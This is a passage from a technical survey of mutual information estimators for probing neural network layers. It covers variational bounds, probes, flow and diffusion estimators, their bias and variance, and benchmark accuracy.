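with equality at $a=Z$. Replacing $\log Z$ by the right-hand side makes the bound looser, but the average of $e^T$ now enters linearly, so a sample average in its place is right on average. Setting $a=e$ gives the bound of Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, or NWJ:

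$$I(H;Y)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{p(h,y)}\,T(h,y)-\mathbb{E}_{p(h)p(y)}\,e^{T(h,y)-1}.$$

For a critic fixed in advance, the expected NWJ estimate never exceeds the true value. The drawback is that the estimate depends on the critic's additive constant. The best critic is the log ratio plus 1, which gives 0.368 nats for the binary unit. Without the added 1, the estimate is $0.368-1/e$, which is zero to three decimals. The Donsker-Varadhan bound gives 0.368 nats with either critic.

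The estimate from a single batch can also be far from the truth, because the guarantee applies only to the average over batches. In the example with a million values, the critic that outputs 30 for a match gives an NWJ estimate of 29.6 nats in nearly every batch. About once in 7,800 batches, it gives roughly minus 31 billion nats, and these rare batches keep the average below the truth. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) proves that even with the best critic, the variance of the estimate grows at least exponentially with the true information.

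The same inequality explains a correction in MINE's training. The gradient of $\log Z$ has $Z$ in its denominator, so estimating $Z$ from one batch biases the gradient. Belghazi and colleagues instead used a running average over recent batches. Poole and colleagues showed that this gives the exact gradient of the bound above with $a$ set to the running average. They recommend reporting the value of that bound, which is valid, instead of MINE's.

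InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018 for training representations, turns the problem into a multiple-choice question. Given one activation vector and all $K$ targets in the batch, which target belongs to it? The estimate is

$$\hat I_{\text{NCE}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{T(h_i,y_i)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{T(h_i,y_j)}}.$$

The numerator is one of the $K$ positive terms in the sum below it, so it can't exceed that sum. The fraction is therefore at most $K$, and the estimate at most $\log K$, for any critic and any data. With a batch of 128, the limit is $\ln 128=4.85$ nats. The estimate equals $\log K$, the entropy of a choice among $K$ equally likely candidates, minus the critic's cross-entropy on that choice, which can't be negative.

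In the example with a million values, InfoNCE returns 4.85 nats in almost every batch, so it has almost no variance but a bias of −9 nats. Raising its ceiling to 13.8 nats would take a batch of a million examples. Poole and colleagues, who first proved that the expected value of InfoNCE is a lower bound, note that one can train the critic on small batches and use a larger batch only for the final measurement. They also propose a compromise between InfoNCE and NWJ, whose weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, raises the ceiling to $\log(K/\alpha)$. At $\alpha=0.01$ and a batch of 128, the ceiling is 9.5 nats, but the variance is higher than InfoNCE's.

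InfoNCE scores every activation vector against every target, so 128 examples give 16,384 pairs. A joint critic takes $h$ and $y$ together as one input and needs a network pass for each pair. A separable critic uses one network to turn $h$ into a vector and another to do the same for $y$, then scores each pair by the inner product of the two vectors, so it needs only 256 passes. Poole and colleagues found that separable critics generally did worse than joint critics with NWJ, while InfoNCE was less sensitive to the choice.

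Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, returns to the Donsker-Varadhan form but limits the influence of any single shuffled pair. It replaces $e^T$ by the nearest value between $e^{-\tau}$ and $e^{\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a number the user chooses:

$$\hat I_{\text{SMILE}}=\mathbb{E}_{p(h,y)}\,T(h,y)-\log\mathbb{E}_{p(h)p(y)}\,\mathrm{clip}\big(e^{T(h,y)},\,e^{-\tau},\,e^{\tau}\big).$$

Clipping is meant to reduce variance. As $\tau$ grows, SMILE approaches MINE, and at $\tau=0$ the second term vanishes and leaves the critic's average score on true pairs. But clipping also weakens the penalty on exaggerated scores. With $\tau=5$, the critic that outputs 30 for a match would give 30 nats even with an unlimited supply of shuffled pairs. The estimate is therefore not guaranteed to be a lower bound, and Song and Ermon put "Lower-bound" in quotation marks in the estimator's full name. Because the method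 relies on a critic that is already close to the true log ratio, they train the critic as an ordinary classifier of true and shuffled pairs and use the clipped formula only to compute the estimate.

### The probe as a special critic

A probe that outputs probabilities $q(y\mid h)$ also defines a critic, $T(h,y)=\log q(y\mid h)/p(y)$. Put this critic into the Donsker-Varadhan bound. For a discrete target, the average over independent pairs becomes

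$$\mathbb{E}_{p(h)p(y)}\frac{q(y\mid h)}{p(y)}=\mathbb{E}_{p(h)}\sum_y p(y)\,\frac{q(y\mid h)}{p(y)}=\mathbb{E}_{p(h)}\sum_y q(y\mid h)=1,$$

because a probe's probabilities sum to one for every $h$. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so only the first term of the bound remains:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(h,y)}\log\frac{q(y\mid h)}{p(y)}=H(Y)-\mathrm{CE}(q).$$

This is the classifier estimate from the previous section. Song and Ermon use the same calculation to put both methods in one framework. For a continuous target, an integral replaces the sum.

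The result explains why rare events don't cause the same problem for a probe. Its normalising term is exactly 1 by construction, so there is no need to estimate it by averaging exponentials over shuffled pairs. For the target with a million values, a probe with a million outputs could give an estimate of 13.8 nats from a few hundred test examples if the entropy is known, but label frequencies in a sample that small aren't enough to estimate the entropy. A critic doesn't require the entropy or normalised scores, but its normalising term has to be estimated from samples.

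Federici, Ruhe and Forré (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Hybrid Mutual Information Estimation*, combine the two. Let $r(h,y)$ be any approximation to the joint distribution. Then

$$I(H;Y)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{p(h,y)}\log\frac{r(h,y)}{p(h)\,p(y)}+\mathbb{E}_{p(h,y)}\,T(h,y)-\log\mathbb{E}_{r(h,y)}\,e^{T(h,y)}.$$

When $r=p(h)p(y)$, the first term is zero and the rest is the Donsker-Varadhan bound. When the critic is constant, the last two terms cancel, and if $r=p(h)q(y\mid h)$, the remaining term is the probe's estimate. Between these extremes, the critic only has to estimate the information that $r$ does not capture, and the variance of its estimate depends on that smaller amount.

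The simplest version sorts the targets into clusters. A probe predicts the cluster from the activations, which is ordinary classification, and the critic learns to tell true pairs from pairs shuffled within a cluster. If the million values fall into 1,000 equal clusters, the probe accounts for up to 6.9 nats and the critic for up to another 6.9. This makes the critic's task much easier, because a shuffled pair now matches by chance once in a thousand times rather than once in a million.

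### Generative estimators

Another family of methods learns models of the distributions themselves, or of processes that generate them. McAllester and Stratos propose the simplest, the difference of entropies. One network learns a distribution $r(y)$ for the target alone, and a second learns $q(y\mid h)$. The estimate is the first network's cross-entropy minus the second's:

$$\hat I_{\text{DoE}}=\mathbb{E}\log\frac{1}{r(y)}-\mathbb{E}\log\frac{1}{q(y\mid h)}.$$

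The first network, $r$, estimates the unknown entropy, and the second, $q$, is the probe. A poor $r$ raises the estimate of mutual information and a poor $q$ lowers it, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. McAllester and Stratos accept this because a cross-entropy can measure a large entropy from a practical number of samples, while a guaranteed lower bound can't. The method requires training a second model, and each model must give a normalised probability or density for its target.

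Normalising flows satisfy that restriction for continuous variables. A flow is an invertible network that transforms a complicated distribution into a simple one, usually a Gaussian, and its layers have a form that makes the change in density easy to compute. A flow can supply $r$ and $q$ above. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, also describe estimators that use flows differently. Since an invertible transformation leaves mutual information unchanged, one flow can transform the activations and another the targets, with training that makes the two results as close as possible to jointly Gaussian. The information then follows from their covariance matrices:

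$$\hat I=\frac12\log\frac{\det\Sigma_{h}\,\det\Sigma_{y}}{\det\Sigma_{hy}},$$

where $\Sigma_h$ and $\Sigma_y$ are the covariances of the transformed activations and targets, and $\Sigma_{hy}$ is the covariance of both together. For two single numbers with correlation 0.9, the formula gives 0.83 nats.

Once the flows are trained, this estimate takes little compute and needs no shuffled pairs. However, the Gaussian assumption may fail. Each flow can freely reshape its own variable, but neither can change how the two variables depend on each other, and that dependence may not be Gaussian in any coordinates. Foresti and colleagues cite a result that bounds the error, for suitably matched models, by the divergence between the true joint distribution and the fitted one. A richer family of distributions would reduce that divergence but make the mutual information harder to compute.

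Diffusion-based estimators drop the fixed family. A diffusion model adds noise to data step by step until almost nothing but noise is left. At each noise level it learns the score, the gradient of the log density, which points towards more probable values. The training signal is available for every example because the trainer knows what noise went in. Franzese, Bounoua and Michiardi (2023), in *MINDE*, compare two such scores. For a layer and a target, the conditional version of their method would learn the score of the noised target $y_t$ alone, $s(y_t)$, and its score given the activations, $s(y_t\mid h)$. The estimate adds up the squared difference over all noise levels:

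$$\hat I_{\text{MINDE}}=\int_0^{t_{\max}}\frac{g_t^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|s(y_t\mid h)-s(y_t)\big\|^2\,dt,$$

where $g_t$ is the strength of the noise at time $t$. If the activations carry no information about the target, the two scores coincide and the integral is zero. In practice one draws a pair and a random time, adds noise to the target, evaluates both scores, and averages over many draws.

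MINDE has two sources of error. The networks only approximate the scores, which can make the estimate too high or too low, and stopping the noise process at a finite time leaves out a small remainder. Running the process longer shrinks the remainder but lets more error from the scores accumulate.

InfoBridge, the estimator of Kholkin and colleagues, has no such remainder because it does not run the data into noise. It starts a random path at the activation vector and makes it end at the target. One set of paths leads to the true targets and another to shuffled ones. A network learns the drift of each set, which is the average direction and speed towards the endpoint, given the starting point, the current position and the time. With $v_{\text{true}}$ and $v_{\text{shuffled}}$ for the two drifts and $\epsilon$ for the variance of the path's random motion per unit of time,

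$$I(H;Y)=\frac{1}{2\epsilon}\int_0^1\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_{\text{true}}-v_{\text{shuffled}}\big\|^2\,dt,$$

where the average is over paths to the true targets. The formula is exact for the ideal drifts, and Kholkin and colleagues call their estimator unbiased only in that sense. It requires distributions with a finite mean. The basic version also assumes that activations and targets have the same number of dimensions, though they describe an extension to unequal ones.

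Both methods need more computation than a critic. In their tests on low-dimensional data, Kholkin and colleagues trained InfoBridge for 100,000 gradient steps on 100,000 examples, and they reported that it needs about as much computation as MINDE. Foresti and colleagues found that the extra computation does not always give a more accurate estimate, because each broad class of estimators was the most accurate on some of their tests.

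A squared difference can't be negative, so when the true information is zero, any disagreement between the two learned scores or drifts produces a positive estimate. Franzese and colleagues point out that errors common to both cancel. Kholkin and colleagues use one network for both drifts, with a binary input that switches between them, and found this more accurate than using two separate networks.

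## Where do bias and variance come from, and how large are they?

A classifier probe's estimate is a measured entropy minus a measured loss. Write $\hat H(Y)$ for the entropy computed from the label frequencies, $\widehat{\mathrm{CE}}(q)$ for the probe's average loss on the test set, and $q^*$ for the predictor with the lowest expected loss in the probe's family, such as the best of all linear classifiers. Adding and subtracting the same terms splits the error of the estimate exactly:

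$$\begin{aligned}\hat I-I(H;Y)={}&\big[\hat H(Y)-H(Y)\big]-\big[\widehat{\mathrm{CE}}(q)-\mathrm{CE}(q)\big]\\&-\big[\mathrm{CE}(q)-\mathrm{CE}(q^*)\big]-\big[\mathrm{CE}(q^*)-H(Y\mid H)\big].\end{aligned}$$

The last two brackets add up to the approximation gap. Neither can be negative, so both make the estimate too low. The second bracket is the sampling error from the finite test set. It averages to zero only if the test examples did not influence the probe (leakage) or the choice of probe (selection).

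| Source of error | Effect on the estimate | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe family too limited | Too low | A richer family |
| Too little training data | Too low | More training examples |
| Label entropy taken from frequencies | Too low | More labels |
| Chance in the test sample | Either way, zero on average | More independent test examples |
| Leakage between training and test sets | Usually too high | Splitting by source |
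| Choosing the best probe on the test set | Too high | Choosing on the validation set |

### Limited families and limited training data

A probe family that is too limited can miss all of the information. In the earlier example of two fair bits whose target is 1 exactly when they differ, the true information is one bit. The best linear classifier can only give each target value a probability of one half, so its estimate is zero, and more data will not raise it.

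A probe trained on limited data has a higher expected loss than the best member of its family. If the probe has $k$ free weights, fitted by maximum likelihood to $n$ examples, the excess is about $k/2n$ nats. This classical approximation assumes that $n$ is much larger than $k$ and that the family contains the true probabilities. A linear probe that predicts 16 parts of speech from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors has $15\times 769=11{,}535$ free weights. With the 204,000 English training words that Pimentel and colleagues used, the excess would be about 0.03 nats. Their Marathi training set has 3,000 words, fewer than the number of weights, so the formula no longer applies, and only early stopping or a penalty on large weights would keep such a probe from memorising its training set.

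The formula also gives a way to check the size of the excess. Halving the training set doubles the excess, so the resulting rise in test loss roughly equals the excess from training on all the data. This check can't detect the loss added by a limited probe family, because that amount doesn't change with the size of the training set.

### The entropy of the labels

The plug-in estimate of $H(Y)$, which puts the observed class frequencies into the entropy formula, is too low on average by about

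$$\frac{C-1}{2N}\ \text{nats}$$

for $C$ classes and $N$ examples. Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, explain the direction: a small sample tends to under-represent rare outcomes or miss them altogether, so the distribution looks less spread out than it is. One can also think of the frequencies as a predictor with $C-1$ free weights. The plug-in entropy is that predictor's loss on the very labels to which it was fitted, and a training loss is too low for the same reason in any model.

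The error is negligible for most probing tasks. It is 0.0003 nats with 16 parts of speech and 25,000 words, and 0.05 nats with 1,000 image classes and 10,000 images. The error lowers the estimated information, so the lower bound still holds. The usual correction, due to Miller and Madow, adds $(C-1)/2N$ back.

The correction fails when the target has very many values, because the formula requires a sample in which each value occurs many times. Suppose a target has a million equally likely values and we have 10,000 examples. Nearly all the examples are different, so the plug-in entropy is about $\ln 10{,}000=9.2$ nats, while the true entropy is 13.8. The formula estimates the error as 50 nats instead of 4.6. In practice we often have to count only the values that occur in the sample, which limits the correction to half a nat. *A Comparative Analysis of Discrete Entropy Estimators for Large-Alphabet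 Problems* reports that simple corrections leave a large bias when the sample is small relative to the number of values. *Sample-Conditional Mixtures of Entropy Estimators for Short Sequences* notes that no entropy estimator is unbiased for every distribution.

This large bias comes with very little variance. *minet*, a paper on software for inferring gene networks, quotes an upper limit of $(\ln N)^2/N$ on the variance of the plug-in estimate, whatever the number of classes. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is therefore at most 0.09 nats, even where the bias is 4.6 nats.

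### Leakage and selection

Leakage usually raises the estimate. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained probes to rank a language model's answers and to predict whether they were correct. In earlier versions, Kirin built several rows of data from each source item and split the rows at random, so the training set included rows from the same items as the test rows. Kirin names this as one of two errors that inflated the earlier results.

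But leakage can also lower a probe's score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) trained a probe to detect when a passage contradicts what a language model has memorised. Each example came in two versions with opposite labels. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, where the probe gave it the label of its near-copy. The probe's accuracy at one layer was 24%, below chance, and rose to 56% when Yen kept each pair in the same set. Leakage between paired examples can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on whether they share a label.

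Choosing the best probe on the test set biases the estimate upward, because the lowest test loss is partly due to luck. Suppose 50 probes are equally good and their test losses differ only by chance, independently and with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats. The lowest loss will be about 0.022 nats below the average. With 1,000 probes the gap is about 0.032 nats, so the bias grows slowly with the number of probes. It grows much faster as the test set shrinks.

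*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) has an extreme case. Its method searches for the direction in activation space that best separates 16 pairs of prompts, then measures the separation on the same 16 pairs. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers used the bootstrap. They drew 16 pairs from the original set at random with replacement, recomputed the separation, and repeated this 1,000 times. For one model, the reported separation was 8.37, which is above the bootstrap's 95% interval of 3.64 to 7.95.

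### The standard error of the loss

The test loss is an average over $N$ examples, so its standard error is $s/\sqrt N$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the loss on single examples. If $s$ is 1.2 nats and the test set has 10,000 independent examples, the standard error is 0.012 nats and the 95% interval is about ±0.024 nats. With the same $s$, the 412 Marathi test words of Pimentel and colleagues would give a standard error of 0.059 nats. When the label frequencies also come from the test set, a better choice for $s$ is the standard deviation of $\log q(y\mid h)/\hat p(y)$ across examples, where $\hat p(y)$ is the observed frequency of label $y$.

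These figures leave out two things that often matter more. First, test examples are rarely independent, since a probe that does badly on one token of a document may do badly on the rest. If each document contributes $m$ tokens whose losses have pairwise correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean is larger by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. For 100 documents of 100 tokens each, a correlation of only 0.05 raises the standard error from 0.012 to 0.029 nats.

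Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error formula for clusters of any size, which adds the products of deviations within each cluster to the usual variance. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was three times the naive one. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) tested a probe on medical records, where several test examples could come from one patient, so it used a bootstrap that draws patients instead of examples. The correction hardly matters when clusters are tiny. Yen's 67 positive examples concerned 63 different people, and the correction barely changed the interval.

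The other omission is the probe itself. The standard error treats the probe as fixed, but a new random seed or another training sample would have produced a different one. How much this matters varies enormously:

- *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained probes to read the state of an Othello board from a network's activations. Over 100 seeds, the standard deviation of the error rate was below 0.1 percentage points.
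- *DirectProbe* (2021) ran each probe ten times on a semantic labelling task with 4,282 training examples and 457 test examples. The best and worst runs of the same probe differed by as much as 4 to 7 points of accuracy.
- In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), three seeds gave accuracies of 48%, 60% and 63% for one model. All the accuracies in its table of seeds are multiples of 1/48, which suggests a test set of about 48 items. If so, the test sample alone would contribute a standard error of some 7 points.

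An average over seeds can also mislead. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which scores probes by a partial correlation, found that on one model four seeds gave about 0.185 and three gave about 0.251. The reported mean of 0.214 is not typical of either group. On GPT-2, the results from 20 seeds agreed to within 0.005, but the paper warns that the resulting interval reflects only variation from the probe's random starting weights, with the dataset and the network held fixed.

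Training many probes and keeping the best on validation data doesn't remove this variance. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes choosing among 100 seeds in this way, and identifies the choice as the main source of uncertainty, because another 100 seeds would have produced a different best probe with a different test result. An interval for a layer's information therefore needs both a bootstrap over documents and several retrained probes. If the bootstrap gives a standard error of 0.029 nats and the whole training procedure varies with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats, the combined standard error is 0.035 nats. The interval is still centred on the estimate's expected value, which is lower than the true information by the approximation gap.

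### Comparing two layers

Researchers often care less about the information in one layer than about the change from one layer to another. Write $G_1$ and $G_2$ for the two approximation gaps. Apart from sampling noise,

$$\hat I_2-\hat I_1=(I_2-I_1)-(G_2-G_1).$$

Subtracting one lower bound on mutual information from another cancels the entropy of the labels, along with any error in it, but not the gaps between the bounds and the true values. The difference between those gaps can be positive or negative, so the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound on the difference in mutual information.

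Suppose the target has ten balanced classes and the test losses are 0.50 nats at one layer and 0.40 at another. The estimates are then 1.80 and 1.90 nats, a rise of 0.10. Since neither layer can carry more than 2.30 nats, the true values lie between 1.80 and 2.30 for the first layer and between 1.90 and 2.30 for the second. The true change could range from a fall of 0.40 to a rise of 0.50. Pimentel and colleagues derive similar limits for their comparison of BERT with fastText, and these also include the unknown gaps. They concede that they cannot correct estimated differences with an impossible sign, such as the one for Basque.

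More test data can make the comparison look more reliable than it is. Both probes are tested on the same examples and tend to have high loss on the same ones, so one should compute the standard error from the per-example differences in loss, as Miller recommends for comparing models. If each mean loss has a standard error of 0.012 nats and the losses have correlation 0.9, the difference has a standard error of $0.012\sqrt{2(1-0.9)}=0.005$ nats. Treating the losses as independent would give 0.017 nats. A difference of 0.10 nats is then about 19 standard errors from zero, which leaves little doubt that the second probe predicts better but doesn't establish that the second layer carries more information.

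### Why a critic's variance grows exponentially

Critics have all the problems of training and leakage that probes have, and one more that appears even when the critic is perfect. The best critic knows the ratio $r=p(h,y)/p(h)p(y)$ for every pair. MINE and NWJ still have to average this ratio over $n$ independent pairs, and Song and Ermon prove that the variance of that average is at least

$$\frac{e^{I(H;Y)}-1}{n}.$$

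The proof needs only the definition of variance and one inequality. The average of $r$ over independent pairs is exactly 1, so for a single pair

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\mathbb{E}_{p(h)p(y)}\,r^2-1=\mathbb{E}_{p(h,y)}\,r-1\ \ge\ e^{\,\mathbb{E}_{p(h,y)}\log r}-1=e^{I(H;Y)}-1.$$

The second equality holds because an average over independent pairs, weighted by $r$, equals an average over true pairs. The inequality holds because the average of a quantity is at least the exponential of its average logarithm, and the average of $\log r$ over true pairs is the mutual information. Averaging over $n$ independent pairs divides the variance by $n$.

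NWJ subtracts this average, so its variance is at least as large. MINE subtracts the logarithm of the average. When the average is near 1, its logarithm changes by about the same amount as the average does, so the same lower bound applies to MINE's variance when $n$ is large.

The limit is an optimistic one. For jointly Gaussian variables, a common test case, a direct calculation gives $(e^{2I}-1)/n$. The table uses $n=10{,}000$.

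| True information (nats) | Least possible variance | Corresponding standard deviation (nats) | Variance for Gaussian variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.0009 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.12 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 48,500 |
| 13.8 | 100 | 10 | 100 million |

Variance is not a problem when the mutual information $I$ is 2.3 nats, the maximum for a label with ten equally common classes. At 10 nats, the standard deviation is 1.5 nats even in the most favourable case, and beyond that, the sample must grow in proportion to $e^I$ to keep the variance constant.

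Repeating the measurement may not reveal the variance. In the earlier example, the layer determines a target with a million equally likely values, so the true information is 13.8 nats. The ratio $r$ is a million for a matching pair and zero for any other. In 99% of samples of 10,000 independent pairs, no pair matches, and NWJ with the perfect critic returns 14.8 nats. In nearly all the rest, one pair matches, and it returns about −85. The average is right and the variance is 100, but ten repetitions would most likely give 14.8 every time.

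InfoNCE has little variance, but because of its ceiling it too needs about $e^I$ examples. SMILE limits the variance by clipping the values it averages to between $e^{-\tau}$ and $e^{\tau}$. A number confined to an interval of width $w$ has variance at most $w^2/4$, so the variance of the clipped average over $n$ pairs is at most $(e^{\tau}-e^{-\tau})^2/4n$, however large the information is. With 10,000 pairs, this limit is 0.0001 for $\tau=1$ and 0.55 for $\tau=5$. However, clipping makes the average a biased estimate of the one the bound requires.

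All these figures are for a critic that is already trained. Poole and colleagues measured bias and variance with the optimal critic, and they note that their analysis assumes unlimited data and no overfitting. A critic trained on a few thousand activations will do worse.

### A limit on every guaranteed lower bound

A better formula might seem to be the way out, but McAllester and Stratos prove that no formula can help as long as one insists on a guarantee. Let $B$ be any method that turns $N$ samples of $(H,Y)$ into a number, and suppose that for every possible distribution this number is a valid lower bound on the mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for any distribution and any $N$ of at least 50, with probability at least 0.96,

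$$B\ \le\ 2\ln N+5\ \text{nats}.$$

Such a method can't certify more than 23.4 nats from 10,000 samples, or more than 32.6 nats from a million. Certifying 100 nats would take at least $10^{20}$ samples.

Mutual information with a discrete target can't exceed the target's entropy, so any guaranteed lower bound on the information is also one on the entropy. It's therefore enough to show that no method can certify a large entropy. The proof starts with a distribution over a vast number of values, sorted by probability. It keeps the probabilities of the top $kN^2$ values and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the next $kN^2$. The altered distribution is hard to tell apart from the original, but it has only $2kN^2$ values, so its entropy is at most $\ln 2kN^2=2\ln N+\ln 2k$.

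A method can't tell from the sample which of the two distributions it came from. Every value outside the top group has a probability of at most $1/kN^2$. There are about $N^2/2$ pairs of draws, so the chance that any such value turns up twice is at most about $1/2k$, as in the birthday problem. If none does, the two distributions produce the same patterns of repeated and unrepeated values with the same probabilities. Those patterns are the only evidence, because the names of the values carry no information about how many others exist. A method that must be right about the impostor must therefore also stay below $2\ln N+\ln 2k$ on the original. Setting $k=34$ is enough for the stated probabilities and makes $\ln 2k$ about 4.2, which is rounded up to 5 in the theorem.

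The limit almost never matters for labels, because information about $C$ classes can't exceed $\ln C$, which is 2.3 nats for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. A sample of 10,000 would reach the limit only with more than ten billion classes, and even a sample of 50 would need several hundred thousand. For labels such as parts of speech or image classes, the errors that matter are the approximation gap and the standard error.

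A rich target, such as a sentence, an image or another layer's activation vector, may share hundreds of nats with a representation, and no feasible sample is large enough to certify that much without further assumptions. Knowing the target's distribution helps, because then only the probe's loss has to be estimated from the sample, and a loss is easy to measure. Huang and colleagues knew the distribution of their generated images, and their estimate of 36.8 bits is above the 33.8 bits that a method without such knowledge could certify from 10,000 examples.

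### Giving up the guarantee

When the entropy is unknown, McAllester and Stratos propose giving up the guarantee and using their difference of entropies, the loss of a model $r(y)$ minus the loss of the probe. The advantage is statistical. If neither model's loss on an example can exceed $F$ nats, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ each average loss over $N$ test examples is within

$$F\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

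of its expected value. For 95% confidence and 10,000 examples, this is 1.4% of $F$. If $F$ is 100 nats, each loss is accurate to 1.4 nats, and nothing in the formula grows exponentially with the information.

What this accuracy can't supply is a direction for the remaining error. The expected estimate differs from the true information by

$$D\big(p(y)\,\|\,r(y)\big)-\mathbb{E}_h D\big(p(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid h)\big),$$

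which is again a difference of two unknown gaps, as in the comparison of layers. McAllester and Stratos add that one can never rule out a far better model of the target, which would show its entropy to be much smaller than it seemed. A long string of digits may look random to every model in use and still be the output of a short program.

On text, where the true information is unknown, the method estimated 120 bits between related news articles and 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. The training sets held about 68,000 and 160,000 pairs, respectively, and no method could have guaranteed more than 39 and 42 bits from samples of that size. On shuffled pairs, which should share no information, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Those errors are small compared with 120 bits, but larger than the entropy of a four-class label, which is at most 2 bits.

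## How accurate are the estimators when the true value is known?

The true mutual information at a real layer is unknown, so researchers test estimators on artificial data built to have a known value. The simplest such data are pairs of correlated Gaussian variables. The mutual information of a pair with correlation $\rho$ is $I=-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$, so one can choose $\rho$ to get any desired value. A correlation of 0.93 gives 1 nat, and 0.991 gives 2 nats. Stacking $d$ independent pairs with the same correlation into two vectors of length $d$ multiplies the value by $d$.

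Gaussian data make an easy test because their mutual information depends only on correlations, which a linear method can measure. Applying an invertible function to either variable makes the test harder without changing the true value. Song and Ermon cubed one variable in each pair. An estimator built on normalising flows was the most accurate on the original Gaussians but did poorly on the cubed data. Foresti and colleagues went further and trained flows to transform Gaussian data into interleaved half-circles, concentric rings and an S-shaped ribbon.

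For images, a different construction draws a class at random and then two different images of that class, one for each side of the pair. If the images share nothing except their class, and the class can be identified from either image without error, the mutual information equals the entropy of the class, which is 2.30 nats for ten equally common classes. Adding noise to the class labels, so that the second image sometimes comes from a random class, lowers this value. Foresti and colleagues made a continuous version by drawing two correlated brightness levels with known mutual information and rescaling two images to match them.

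The assumption that each image determines its class is safe for handwritten digits but doubtful for photographs of similar animals. When it fails, the class entropy is only an upper bound on the true mutual information.

*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) tests estimators on Gaussians and on same-class pairs of digits and of film reviews, with true values from 2 to 10 bits. Ordinary InfoNCE could not return more than 6 bits because the batch size was 64. The paper's proposed modification of InfoNCE followed the true value most closely on all three kinds of data. Estimation is easier when the true value is low. *Multimodal Datasets with Controllable Mutual Information* (2025) describes ten sets of 10,000 paired synthetic images, across which the true value rises about fiftyfold to 1.39. Every estimator tested followed the rise.

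### Seven estimators between 0 and 10 nats

The broadest comparison, a July 2026 benchmark by Foresti and colleagues, covers three critics (MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE), two versions of the diffusion estimator MINDE, and two nearest-neighbour methods, KSG and WKL, which train no network. MINDE-C adds noise to one variable and conditions on the other, while MINDE-J adds noise to both. KSG (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger) compares the density of the data around each pair with the density around each of its two members separately. The benchmark doesn't include a classifier probe.

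The true mutual information ranged from 0 to 10 nats in steps of one, in one to three dimensions, with ten random seeds for each setting. The table gives some of the errors, in nats, for Gaussian data with 10,000 samples and for the S-shaped distortion.

| Estimator | Gaussian, true value 1 | Gaussian, 5 | Gaussian, 10 | S-curve, 1 | S-curve, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 0.01 | 0.83 | 3.79 | 0.26 | 2.75 |
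| WKL | 0.02 | 0.64 | 3.01 | 0.26 | 1.80 |
| MINE | 0.02 | 0.30 | 3.88 | 0.27 | 2.63 |
| NWJ | 0.03 | 0.48 | 4.59 | 0.28 | 2.69 |
| InfoNCE | 0.02 | 0.30 | 3.89 | 0.56 | 3.19 |
| MINDE-C | 0.11 | 0.38 | 2.28 | 0.24 | 2.18 |
| MINDE-J | 0.61 | 1.17 | 1.94 | 0.10 | 1.51 |

At 1 nat on Gaussian data, every method except MINDE-J is within about a tenth of a nat of the true value. At 10 nats, even the best method is off by almost 2 nats. Distorting the data reduces accuracy as much as raising the true value does. On the S-curve, InfoNCE is off by more than half a nat when the true value is 1 nat. MINDE-J is the least accurate method in the first column and the most accurate in the fourth.

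Part of the difficulty at 10 nats is numerical. A single pair of Gaussian variables needs a correlation about one billionth below 1 to share 10 nats of information. An estimator that measures this gap as two billionths underestimates the mutual information by 0.35 nats. A layer with hundreds of units can spread the same information over many weaker correlations, which are easier to measure.

#### Why more data stops helping

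In a separate experiment with one-dimensional variables, Foresti and colleagues varied the training sample and the size of the critic. For InfoNCE with 64 hidden units, the average error fell as follows:

| Training samples | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (nats) | 3.07 | 1.65 | 1.20 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Nearly all the improvement comes before 2,000 samples, and a critic twice as wide ends at the same error of 1.07 nats. This plateau reflects the batch size and the range of true values tested more than any difficulty in learning from 10,000 samples. InfoNCE estimates cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, and in the benchmark's high-dimensional tests they never exceeded 6.24 nats, which is $\ln 512$. Estimates for true values of 7, 8, 9 and 10 nats must therefore fall short by at least 0.76, 1.76, 2.76 and 3.76 nats. Averaged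 over all eleven true values, these shortfalls alone come to 0.82 nats. A larger batch would lower the error.

MINE has no such ceiling, but its variance grows exponentially with the mutual information. With 64 hidden units, its average error also levelled off at about 1.4 nats.

#### Sample size and dimension

The next table gives average estimates, not errors. The first two columns are for four-dimensional Gaussian data with a true value of 8 nats. The last two are for 64-dimensional data with a true value of 128 nats and 100,000 samples. The "uniform" data are the same kind of Gaussian data, transformed by an invertible function that makes every coordinate uniform.

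| Estimator | 8 nats, 1,000 samples | 8 nats, 100,000 samples | 128 nats, Gaussian | 128 nats, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 5.16 | 7.38 | 4.95 | 4.50 |
| WKL | 8.62 | 8.23 | 60.73 | 10.06 |
| MINE | 6.71 | 6.66 | 9.51 | 9.21 |
| NWJ | 5.71 | 5.71 | 5.84 | 5.87 |
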